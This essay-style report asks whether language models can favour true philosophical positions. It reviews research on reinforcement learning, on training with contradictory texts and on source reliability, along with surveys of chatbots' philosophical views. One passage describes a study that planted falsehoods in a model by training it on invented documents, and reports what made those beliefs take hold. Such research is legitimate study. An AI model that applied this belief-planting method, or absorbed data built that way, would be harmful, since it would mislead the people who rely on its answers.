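If they are right, philosophy poses a difficulty, because an AI system can propose a new theory of knowledge but nothing in its experience will show whether the theory is true. The system could still improve on individual philosophers by combining what they know, or by using abilities it gained in fields with better feedback. Researchers disagree about how much feedback adds to a language model's abilities.

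### Whether rewards create ability or select it

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a problem several times and a program checks each answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less so. The method suits mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. It raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

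If rewards only select among abilities a base model has, the model may already write excellent philosophical arguments on rare occasions, and we would need a way to pick them out. But if rewards create new abilities, a model trained on philosophical text alone may never gain the corresponding abilities in philosophy.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for selection. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, which is 92% when p is 1% and k is 256. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256.

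| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but worse with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On another test, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them.

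Lucky guesses explain little of this. On a test of school mathematics, a base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved.

In the same study, models did acquire new abilities by imitation. A small model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved many problems that its base model could not, even with many attempts. So imitation can expand a model's abilities if the text records good reasoning in enough detail, as Ruan and colleagues' experiments with reconstructed thoughts also suggest. Published philosophy often doesn't record reasoning in that much detail.

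Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a model can learn something new even if its pass@256 falls. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one of them succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. In their experiments, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable. When they trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

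Another objection, from *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), is that the measure ignores reliability. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts gets the same credit as one that solves it every time. This seriously weakens the case for calling a rare success an ability. In mathematics a program can find the one correct answer among 256, but a philosopher would have to judge all 256 essays.

The clearest evidence that rewards can create ability comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They adapted an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by patterns of coloured tape. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a four-billion-parameter model never produced a complete solution, even with 128 attempts at each.

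Rewarding complete solutions did not work at first because the model produced none. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. Progress soon stalled with hardly any complete solutions, and they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Models trained this way on other tasks could handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but they still did badly on problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

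Philosophers can give partial credit for valid steps and consistent claims, but they have no equivalent of the final test, which the model needed to get from partly working programs to complete solutions. A model rewarded only for validity and consistency might learn to write valid, consistent arguments from poor premises.

Whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities may depend on the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) concludes that gains in mathematics mostly draw on what the base model could already do, but that training on a logic puzzle that was probably rare in pretraining text expanded the range of problems models could solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities arise when training combines smaller steps the model can already perform. According to the survey *Reward Modeling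 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), rewards mainly help a model select correct solutions to problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

### Mathematics and forecasting in 2026

AI systems now prove theorems that no human expert had proved. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

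In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction.

Neither a vote among experts nor selecting the right expert can explain these results, because no expert had the proof. Generalisation might explain them, if the models combined known techniques in new ways, and so might abilities gained from rewards. We can't tell from the proofs alone how much each stage of training contributed.

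A reliable check lets people trust work that is too long to read. Nobody could read 17 million lines, but a computer can check them without relying on a reader's judgment. A philosophical argument of that length would be useless, because readers would have to judge it themselves. Checks also catch errors quickly. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts one day in October and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

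Where mathematicians still rely on human referees, they can judge whether a result is true separately from how well it is written. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, and about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A referee for a philosophy journal can also praise the prose of a paper whose conclusion seems false, but has no proof to settle the question.

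Forecasters have to wait for their results, but they do get them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column below converts each average score into the probability that the bots would have given an outcome if the professionals had given it 50%. The 2026 figures for summer come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

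| Period | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer difference is far too small to show that either team was better (p = 0.935). Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

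A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of ten. In spring, teams had also stopped improving at about ten members and then got worse. The platform chooses its ten bots by their scores on a separate set of questions, so the vote works well partly because most of the bots have already been excluded for scoring lower. Philosophers have no such scores to use in choosing voters. They can choose by reputation, but that may just select the members of a dominant school.

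One result from the spring tournament is more encouraging for philosophy. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair. Developers train this kind of reasoning largely on mathematics and programming, so some of the ability seems to carry over to questions about elections and car sales. But forecasters, unlike philosophers, can check whether it has carried over by waiting a few months.

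Forecasters still disagree about whether language models predict as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that leading models are probably now level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, saying that models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it makes a fair point that short-term questions limit what such contests can show. Asking more questions and waiting longer for outcomes could resolve much of this disagreement, unlike the one over Newcomb's problem.

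### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether it can automate AI research measure only the verifiable part. In their own first tests, leading AI agents carried out open-ended research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

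This is what we would expect if models learn most where programs can check their answers, but it could have other explanations. A research project is long, and an agent can fail because it loses track of its aims or uses its time poorly, which has little to do with whether anyone can verify the conclusion. The proofs of autumn 2026 also show that AI can solve some open problems when the final answer is checkable, even if reaching it takes a lot of invention.

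The reviewers' verdicts are opinions too, and models do not yet reliably match experts' judgments of research proposals. But in AI research, people can eventually test whether a rejected idea works. If reviewers reject a philosophy paper because its central intuition seems wrong, later philosophers may overrule them, but only with more opinions.

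## Training experiments on texts that contradict each other

Philosophical texts contradict each other, and there is no agreed answer key. Researchers can recreate these conditions in a subject where they know the answers. They write texts that contradict each other and train a model on those texts alone, without the answer key. If the model still favours the right answers, it must have learned to do so by predicting the texts, without any outcome signal.

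### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, including factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marked which solution was correct.

In some corpora the errors were unrelated. In simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x, for example, a mistake in the last step might give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next problem would contain a different kind of mistake. In other corpora the errors were coherent, meaning that a single false rule produced every wrong answer to problems of one type. The rule a(b + c) = ab + c, for instance, always turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

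The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability that the model gives to the correct solution and to every wrong solution that the error generator could have written:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ<sub>i</sub> P(wrong<sub>i</sub>))

Half of the solutions to each problem in the training text are correct, so a model that reproduces the text's frequencies scores exactly 50%. Such a model also has the lowest cross-entropy. A model that scores above 50% favours correct solutions more than a perfect predictor would.

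| Parameters | Share against scattered errors | Share against coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the correct answers, and only against scattered errors. A second corpus, made with a different generator, gave almost the same figure at that size, 59.4%. Small models assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, so their low scores don't show that they favour false answers. In a related test with no errors in the training text, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

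Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over coherent errors. The shares were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

Ordinary prose gave a similar result. Krestnikov altered Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", and trained models on an equal mix of original and altered text. On new paragraphs, the models assigned the original a higher probability than the altered version only 45.9% to 48.7% of the time.

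When one side was more common, the model favored it. When 60% of the training solutions followed a coherent false rule, the smallest model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90%.

### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the effect

Many studies use a simpler test, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to one particular wrong answer. Krestnikov also relied on this test in the first version of the paper, but explains in the latest version why it is misleading and withdraws several claims that depended on it.

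Suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, about the average for Krestnikov's scattered errors, and a model cannot predict which one will appear. If it assigns 50% to the correct answer and divides the rest equally, each wrong answer gets about 4.2%. The correct answer then wins every comparison with a single wrong answer, although the model assigns it no more probability than all the wrong answers combined.

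At 86 million parameters, the model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs, which is 37.4 points above chance. On the share measure, it was 9.0 points above chance. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 71.7% of pairs, even though its share was far below 50%.

Krestnikov originally argued that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress than error. One key experiment replaced a single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem. The correct solution then won 79.1% of its paired comparisons with a false one, up from 47.0%, which looked like strong support. But its share of the probability barely changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second false rule had only split the probability of error between two wrong solutions.

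Splitting errors among several wrong answers can still change what a model writes at temperature 0, just as it can change the outcome of a vote among experts. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models write their own solutions at temperature 0, those trained on scattered errors solved 52.8% of problems and those trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. If a philosophical question has only two serious answers, errors can't be split among several wrong ones.

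### Errors that a model can predict

Coherent rules differ from scattered errors in several ways, so Krestnikov ran a further experiment to isolate one of them. Each problem had about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers. Krestnikov chose which one appeared in the corpus either at random or by using a hidden selector, such as the last digit of a number in the problem, to look up an error in a table of ten. A model that learned the selector could predict the error.

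These are the results for new problems at 474 million parameters, again with a baseline of about 50%.

| How the corpus picked the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% |

The selector that was easiest to learn gave the lowest share. The contrast between random errors and the one-digit selector persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. With the one-digit selector, the correct answer was still the most probable, at roughly 43%. The wrong answer that the selector picked received 24%, and other wrong answers received the remaining third. These results do not show that the models came to believe the false system. Krestnikov could not determine whether the low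 share reflects a shift toward that system or just less confidence in the arithmetic.

One coherent false rule did lose probability to the correct answer. It added the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although each problem had only one wrong answer, which was as long as the right one. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So coherence doesn't guarantee that a false system survives training, and nobody yet knows which other properties matter.

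Many philosophers count simplicity in a theory's favour. To test whether prediction also favours simpler rules, Krestnikov made the false rule more complicated by having it add one of 4, 16 or 64 constants, depending on the first number in the problem. If prediction penalised arbitrary complexity, the correct answer's share should have risen. At 86 million parameters it was 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, lower than with a single constant. This gives no support to the idea that prediction automatically favours simpler theories. However, the models had learned the larger sets of constants less well, so the experiment is not a clean test of how they treat a complex theory they have mastered.

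### Authors who are right about other things

Krestnikov's corpora have no authors, but a real text usually contains clues about who wrote it. If some authors are right about many subjects, a model can learn to group them and use this grouping on subjects where it has little other evidence. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models learn to distinguish truth from common falsehoods this way. Their proposal builds on the idea that a predictor infers a hidden author, and extends it to groups of authors.

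They tested the proposal on artificial arithmetic. Each of four operators had a true and a false meaning, so "op(3, 2)" might be 5 for a truthful author and 1 for an untruthful one. They trained the model on text in which some authors used all four operators and others used only three. They then checked which meaning the model assigned to the fourth operator for the authors who hadn't used it.

If the training text included a group of authors who were truthful about everything, the model predicted that a mostly truthful author would also be truthful about the missing operator. In another corpus, every author was right about some operators and wrong about others, with little overlap. Each operator still had at least one author who used it correctly, but the model predicted that the most truthful author would be wrong about the missing one, because the known author with the most similar record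 was wrong about it.

They also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chatbot model, on true answers to questions that people often get wrong. On unrelated questions of the same kind, truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, as graded by another model. Training on ordinary trivia produced no such gain. On a different collection of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from quirks of the original questions, many of which rest on a false assumption and have "no" as the right answer.

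In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues show that a model can learn such a signal without stylistic cues. They trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The models first memorised the facts, and much later began to represent whether the first statement was true, which helped them predict the second. The predictions of Llama 3, a full-sized model with 8 billion parameters, also depended on whether earlier sentences were true. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct ending of the next sentence about 4.5 times less probability than after true ones.

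In these experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues treat the most frequent answer for a given subject as true, while Joshi and colleagues treat what most experts in a field accept as true. If the false statements had come from a rival system as common as the true one, the same internal signal would have separated the two systems without indicating which was true.

Philosophy may also lack the kind of group that Joshi and colleagues' models needed, one whose members tend to be right across many questions. Philosophers' answers to different questions are only weakly correlated, so philosophers may each be right about different questions, as in the corpus where truthfulness did not carry over. A model might instead group philosophers with careful authors in other fields. That would help if people who are careful about chemistry also tend to be right about free will, which nobody has shown.

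### Labels, style and repetition

Models can also learn from a source's track record that it is reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings. The training text contained definitions, such as one linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about "xyz". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the other never did.

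The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags, but without any questions to confirm or contradict them. The model answered later questions better when the new definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear, and it was greater in larger models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as a kind of inference to the best explanation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain the rest of the data.

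When 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true definitions with the unreliable tag. It did so even though the training text included answers that contradicted those false definitions.

A source counts as reliable in this experiment if its statements help predict other text. A philosopher can meet that standard by being influential. Lewis's arguments, sound or not, help predict thousands of later papers because other philosophers restate and discuss them. His critics' papers might help much less, even if the critics are right.

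A text's style and spelling also affect which claims a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on contradictory biographies of invented people. The model gave more probability to details from newspaper-style text than to those from novel-style text in 63.9% of comparisons, and to details from well-spelled text than to those from badly spelled text in 59.5%. Each comparison had one answer per style, so splitting probability among several answers cannot explain the result.

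Li and colleagues think models favour formal text because it has usually agreed with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported one side or the other. When both styles had equal support, the preference for newspaper style disappeared. When the details in the novel-style text had nine times as much support as those in the newspaper-style text, the model came to favour novel style, even for people about whom it had no supporting text. A model could therefore be biased against an obscure philosopher with an eccentric style before it has learned anything about the philosopher's arguments.

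Later work suggests that such cues matter less when many texts make the same claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot model on thousands of invented documents that all supported some falsehood, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. It made no difference whether they attributed the documents to famous institutions, invented ones or none. Clear statements of the claim and consistency between documents had far more effect. Perhaps style and reputation matter mainly when the evidence is otherwise evenly balanced, as it was for Li and colleagues' invented people.

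Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility when the conflicting texts are in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* and found that they favoured information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference.

Ordinary pretraining text often lacks source labels, so *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Developers can add labels, such as each document's web address. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with the address in front of each document needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained without addresses on 100 billion. Adding quality scores had no noticeable effect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that addresses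 still helped when scrambled into meaningless codes, and concluded that they work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Labelling philosophical texts might similarly help a model distinguish the schools, without helping it choose between them.

None of these studies establishes whether a model's trust in a source that is accurate on checkable questions extends to uncheckable ones. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a suitable test. A fictional informant with a known record of accuracy gives either a natural or a spiritual explanation of the same event, and neither explanation is known to be correct. Comparing the model's responses to the two explanations shows how far its trust in the informant extends. The same design would work with an informant who is excellent at logic and gives an opinion on Newcomb's problem.

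### Whether a philosophical school resembles a coherent error

If a philosophical school makes mistakes, they are probably systematic. Someone who knows that an author is a consequentialist can usually predict the author's verdict on pushing a man off a footbridge. Other consequentialists have defended that verdict many times, in similar terms. If consequentialism is false, it is therefore more like the mistaken rule a(b + c) = ab + c than like a set of random slips. Krestnikov's results suggest that training a model to predict text would not, by itself, filter it out.

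Philosophers also make scattered errors, such as misquoting Kant, confusing necessary with sufficient conditions and losing track of a negation. Training a model to predict text might favour the truth over these errors, so the model could write consequentialist papers with fewer of them than most consequentialists do, without being any better at judging consequentialism.

But the analogy is limited, because rival schools share many premises, answer each other in print, and may differ in how well they fit the rest of human knowledge. None of this is true of the two systems in Krestnikov's main corpora. Setting x = 1 would show that 3(2x + 5) is 21 while the false rule gives 11, but no text in the main corpora includes such a check.

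In a supplementary experiment, Krestnikov did include checks, using problems with coherent errors in which part of the solution depended on verification in another area of mathematics. The correct solution won 70.9% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters and 60.5% at 86 million, compared with 47.2% and 51.4% without the checks. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that prediction can choose between schools, but Krestnikov measured only pairs here, so splitting may account for some or all of the improvement.

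Shared premises could help in a similar way in philosophy, since a critic can use them to show that a theory contradicts something its defenders accept. But the defenders can give up the premise, as consequentialists do with the intuition about the footbridge. A false rule of algebra is harder to defend this way, because rejecting the arithmetic it contradicts would require many other changes.

A model is more likely to see both sides of a philosophical dispute together than two conflicting claims about an ordinary fact. *The SMeL Test* points out that models seldom see two contradictory documents together, but a philosophy paper often quotes the argument it attacks. Still, judging the attack helps a model predict text only if the attack's quality affects what people write next, and good and bad objections may both just lead to more replies.

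There is better evidence that it matters how well a claim fits with the model's other knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant 24 falsehoods and found that claims took hold more firmly when the model had assigned them a higher probability before training. This prior probability explained about 60% of the variation on most of their measures. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. For example, a model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

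Those falsehoods conflicted, often obviously, with facts the model had already learned. Some philosophical positions can be tested against other knowledge in the same way. For instance, people who think that only the present exists have to reconcile this with relativity, which allows observers to disagree about what is happening now. The dispute over Newcomb's problem can't be tested this way, because one-boxers and two-boxers accept the same facts about the boxes and the predictor. So if prediction can favour one school over another, it will probably do so only on some questions.

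Models do not use background knowledge steadily, even where it could help. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3, a large open model, saved at different points in pretraining. They showed each version some obviously true and obviously false statements, then asked about surprising ones, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Over the course of pretraining, the model switched back and forth between judging by what was true and judging by what sounded true, although its performance on standard tests was stable. Larger models were steadier on easy tasks but showed the same swings on harder ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which prevails.

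### An experiment with rival schools

Krestnikov notes that nobody has yet run this kind of controlled test on competing real-world systems of knowledge. An intermediate step would be to invent two schools of thought and add the missing features of philosophy one at a time.

Suppose the texts concern imaginary stones with five visible features, and the authors disagree about which stones are "sound". The researchers have a rule that determines which stones are sound, but no text reports a test of soundness. Half the authors apply the researchers' rule. The other half apply a rival rule that is equally complicated and produces the same answer for 70% of stones. The researchers would train separate models on several versions of the corpus.

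| Version | What the texts contain |
|---|---|
| Separate schools | Each school's verdicts and reasons, with no mention of the other school |
| Shared premises | The same, plus general principles that both schools accept and that conflict with the rival rule in some cases |
| Sound replies | The same as shared premises, plus objections that point out this conflict |
| Empty replies | The same as shared premises, plus equally confident objections that point out nothing |
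| Wider fit | Separate schools, plus measurements of other properties of the stones that count against the rival rule after two or three steps of reasoning |

In half of the runs, the researchers would swap the rules, so that the premises, replies and measurements favoured the other one. Any preference a model had for one rule itself would then cancel out. The researchers would also vary the size of each school and which school wrote in formal prose.

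The test would use new stones on which the schools disagree, and prompts that give no hint of the author. Each question has only two answers, so researchers can add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each answer. This keeps an answer from seeming less likely because its probability is split among several wordings. The baseline is the share of authors who belong to the true school. The researchers should also let the model reason in writing before it answers, since it may be able to resolve the conflict but not apply the resolution in a quick prediction.

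If the true rule stayed at its baseline in every version, that would be strong evidence that prediction reproduces schools without choosing between them, at least at the sizes tested. If sound and empty replies helped equally, the model would be responding to the presence of criticism, not its content. If only wider fit helped, that would suggest that models can judge between schools on questions connected to the rest of knowledge, but it would give little reason to expect them to do so on Newcomb's problem.

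Old scientific disputes would allow a more realistic test. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1950, when most geologists rejected continental drift, and compare the probability it gives to drift with the proportion of authors who accepted it. They would need many such disputes, including ones where the majority was right, and would have to choose them before seeing any results. If models regularly gave the eventual winner a higher probability than its share of authors at the time, real texts must contain cues that the toy corpora lack. But evidence later settled all of these disputes, and some of that evidence may already have been in the texts. It is unclear how many philosophical disputes are like that.

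## The philosophical positions models state as their own

If a user asks a chatbot for its own view on free will or Newcomb's problem, it will usually pick a side. Several people have put the PhilPapers questions to chatbots in this way and compared the responses with philosophers' answers. Their surveys are small and informal, but all suggest that models largely agree with one another on many questions that divide philosophers, sometimes on an answer that most philosophers don't give.

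### Answers to the PhilPapers questions

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the survey to various models. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he found that they "tend to compress the disagreement space". This was surprising because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models also departed from philosophers on some questions, such as by favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat and choosing reasons over value as the basic normative concept.

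Freeborn thinks the answers align with the beliefs of two communities outside academic philosophy. Bayesian rationalists, many of whom write on the forum LessWrong, try to reason by the rules of probability. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

In an informal survey from early 2026, each model answered a set of philosophical questions five times at its default temperature. In every run, every model accepted that people can know some things a priori, without relying on experience. All of them diverted the trolley in the Switch case, and none pushed the man off the footbridge. The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, took one box in Newcomb's problem every time. On three other questions, the models endorsed a position far more often than philosophers did.

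| Position | Models | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| There is a hard problem of explaining why physical processes produce conscious experience | 90% | 62% |
| Questions about what exists have answers, but not deep ones (deflationary realism) | 83% | 28% |
| Society should revise its racial categories | 83% | 32% |

The models also tended to answer that there is only a little philosophical knowledge, whereas most philosophers answered "a lot".

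Five identical answers don't show that a model would always answer that way. A model that chose one box 55% of the time would do so in all five runs about one time in twenty.

*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* describes an earlier trial, from January 2025, in which five models each answered 40 questions once. The prompt asked how they would answer "if you had opinions on them". All five accepted atheism and compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine what they do. They differed on several other questions, as these answers from four of the models show.

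| Question | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Theory of right action | Deontology | Virtue ethics | Virtue ethics | Consequentialism and deontology combined |
| Push the man off the footbridge? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Do abstract objects exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leans no |
| Would a person survive a teletransporter? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

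The reasons these models gave did not follow a single school. DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology but defended diverting the trolley on consequentialist grounds, and GPT-4o chose virtue ethics but chose to push the man to minimise harm. Philosophers' answers are also only weakly correlated, so such combinations aren't necessarily confused. But we would also expect them if a model gave each question a familiar answer without checking it against the others.

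### Why models take one box

Newcomb's problem is the clearest case of models agreeing on a view that only a minority of philosophers hold. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports that all nine models tested in June 2025 chose one box over two, although Mistral Small did so only after the user insisted on a choice. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* found the same for seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3. All seven also answered one-third to the Sleeping Beauty problem, another minority view among philosophers.

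This would be very unlikely if models were averaging over professional philosophers. Of the philosophers who picked a side in Newcomb's problem, 44.4% chose one box, so a model that always gave the majority answer would take both. If nine models sampled independently from the philosophers' answers, the chance that all nine would choose one box is less than one in a thousand.

But philosophers are not the only people who write about Newcomb's problem. In a 2013 survey of the LessWrong community, 63% favoured one box and 7% favoured two, so 90% of those who picked a side were one-boxers. Suppose a share s of the training text on the problem came from authors who divided like them, and the rest from authors who divided like the philosophers. One-boxers would then have written a share of

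0.9s + 0.444(1 − s)

This exceeds one half once s is above about 12%. If the rest came from decision theorists, who favour two-boxing much more strongly, s would have to be above about 41%. A modest amount of forum writing could therefore make one-boxing the majority view in the training text, and a model sampled at a low temperature would then choose one box nearly every time. Nobody seems to have counted how much of the text comes from each group.

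The models' answers to a third puzzle, the smoking lesion, also point toward LessWrong. In the puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. A simple evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. A causal decision theorist who enjoys smoking smokes. All the models in the 2026 test chose to smoke, except Qwen3-Max, which declined to answer. One-boxing and smoking together fit functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, developed with Nate Soares. It tells agents to choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor's model of them. The match is only suggestive, since more sophisticated evidential theorists may also smoke.

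There are other explanations. Human raters might prefer one-boxing answers because they sound thoughtful and cooperative, or AI companies might be copying one another's methods. The wording could matter too, because a model asked what "you" would do might answer as a machine. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reasoned that a predictor could foresee its choice because its decision depends on its programming and inputs. One-boxing could also be correct, and the models could have reached that answer by reasoning.

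A variation on the problem gives some evidence about whether the models were reasoning. The 2026 test asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs become:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01.

Evidential decision theory now recommends taking both boxes, as causal decision theory already did. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok calculated much the same figures but still took one box. Claude also kept its answer, arguing that the structure of the problem had not changed.

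*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* suggests that models which switched were not reasoning from principle. That seems wrong, because a principled evidential decision theorist should switch unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Claude may have kept its answer because it assumed a near-perfect predictor. Grok's calculation did not assume one, so it seems more likely that Grok repeated a familiar conclusion.

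### One default view among several

These surveys are evidence against the simplest version of the averaged position hypothesis, in which a model reports the majority view of professional philosophers. Models could still be reporting the majority view of a different population of authors. The results are also consistent with a distribution over philosophical schools from which the Assistant persona regularly draws the same views.

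The positions models state change with context, which suggests a distribution of views rather than a single one. The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a test in which leading models diverge on ethical dilemmas. Priming models with deontological ideas made them much more sceptical of consequentialist arguments, while priming them with consequentialist ideas had a weaker effect. This difference suggests that models adopt some schools more easily than others.

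*Worldviews in Large Language Models* tested several short instructions, including "You are a philosopher", which changed only a few of the models' positions. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care changed more than half of them. The models moved toward the outlook that prompt described. For example, they became more likely to say that truth is relative and that nature is conscious.

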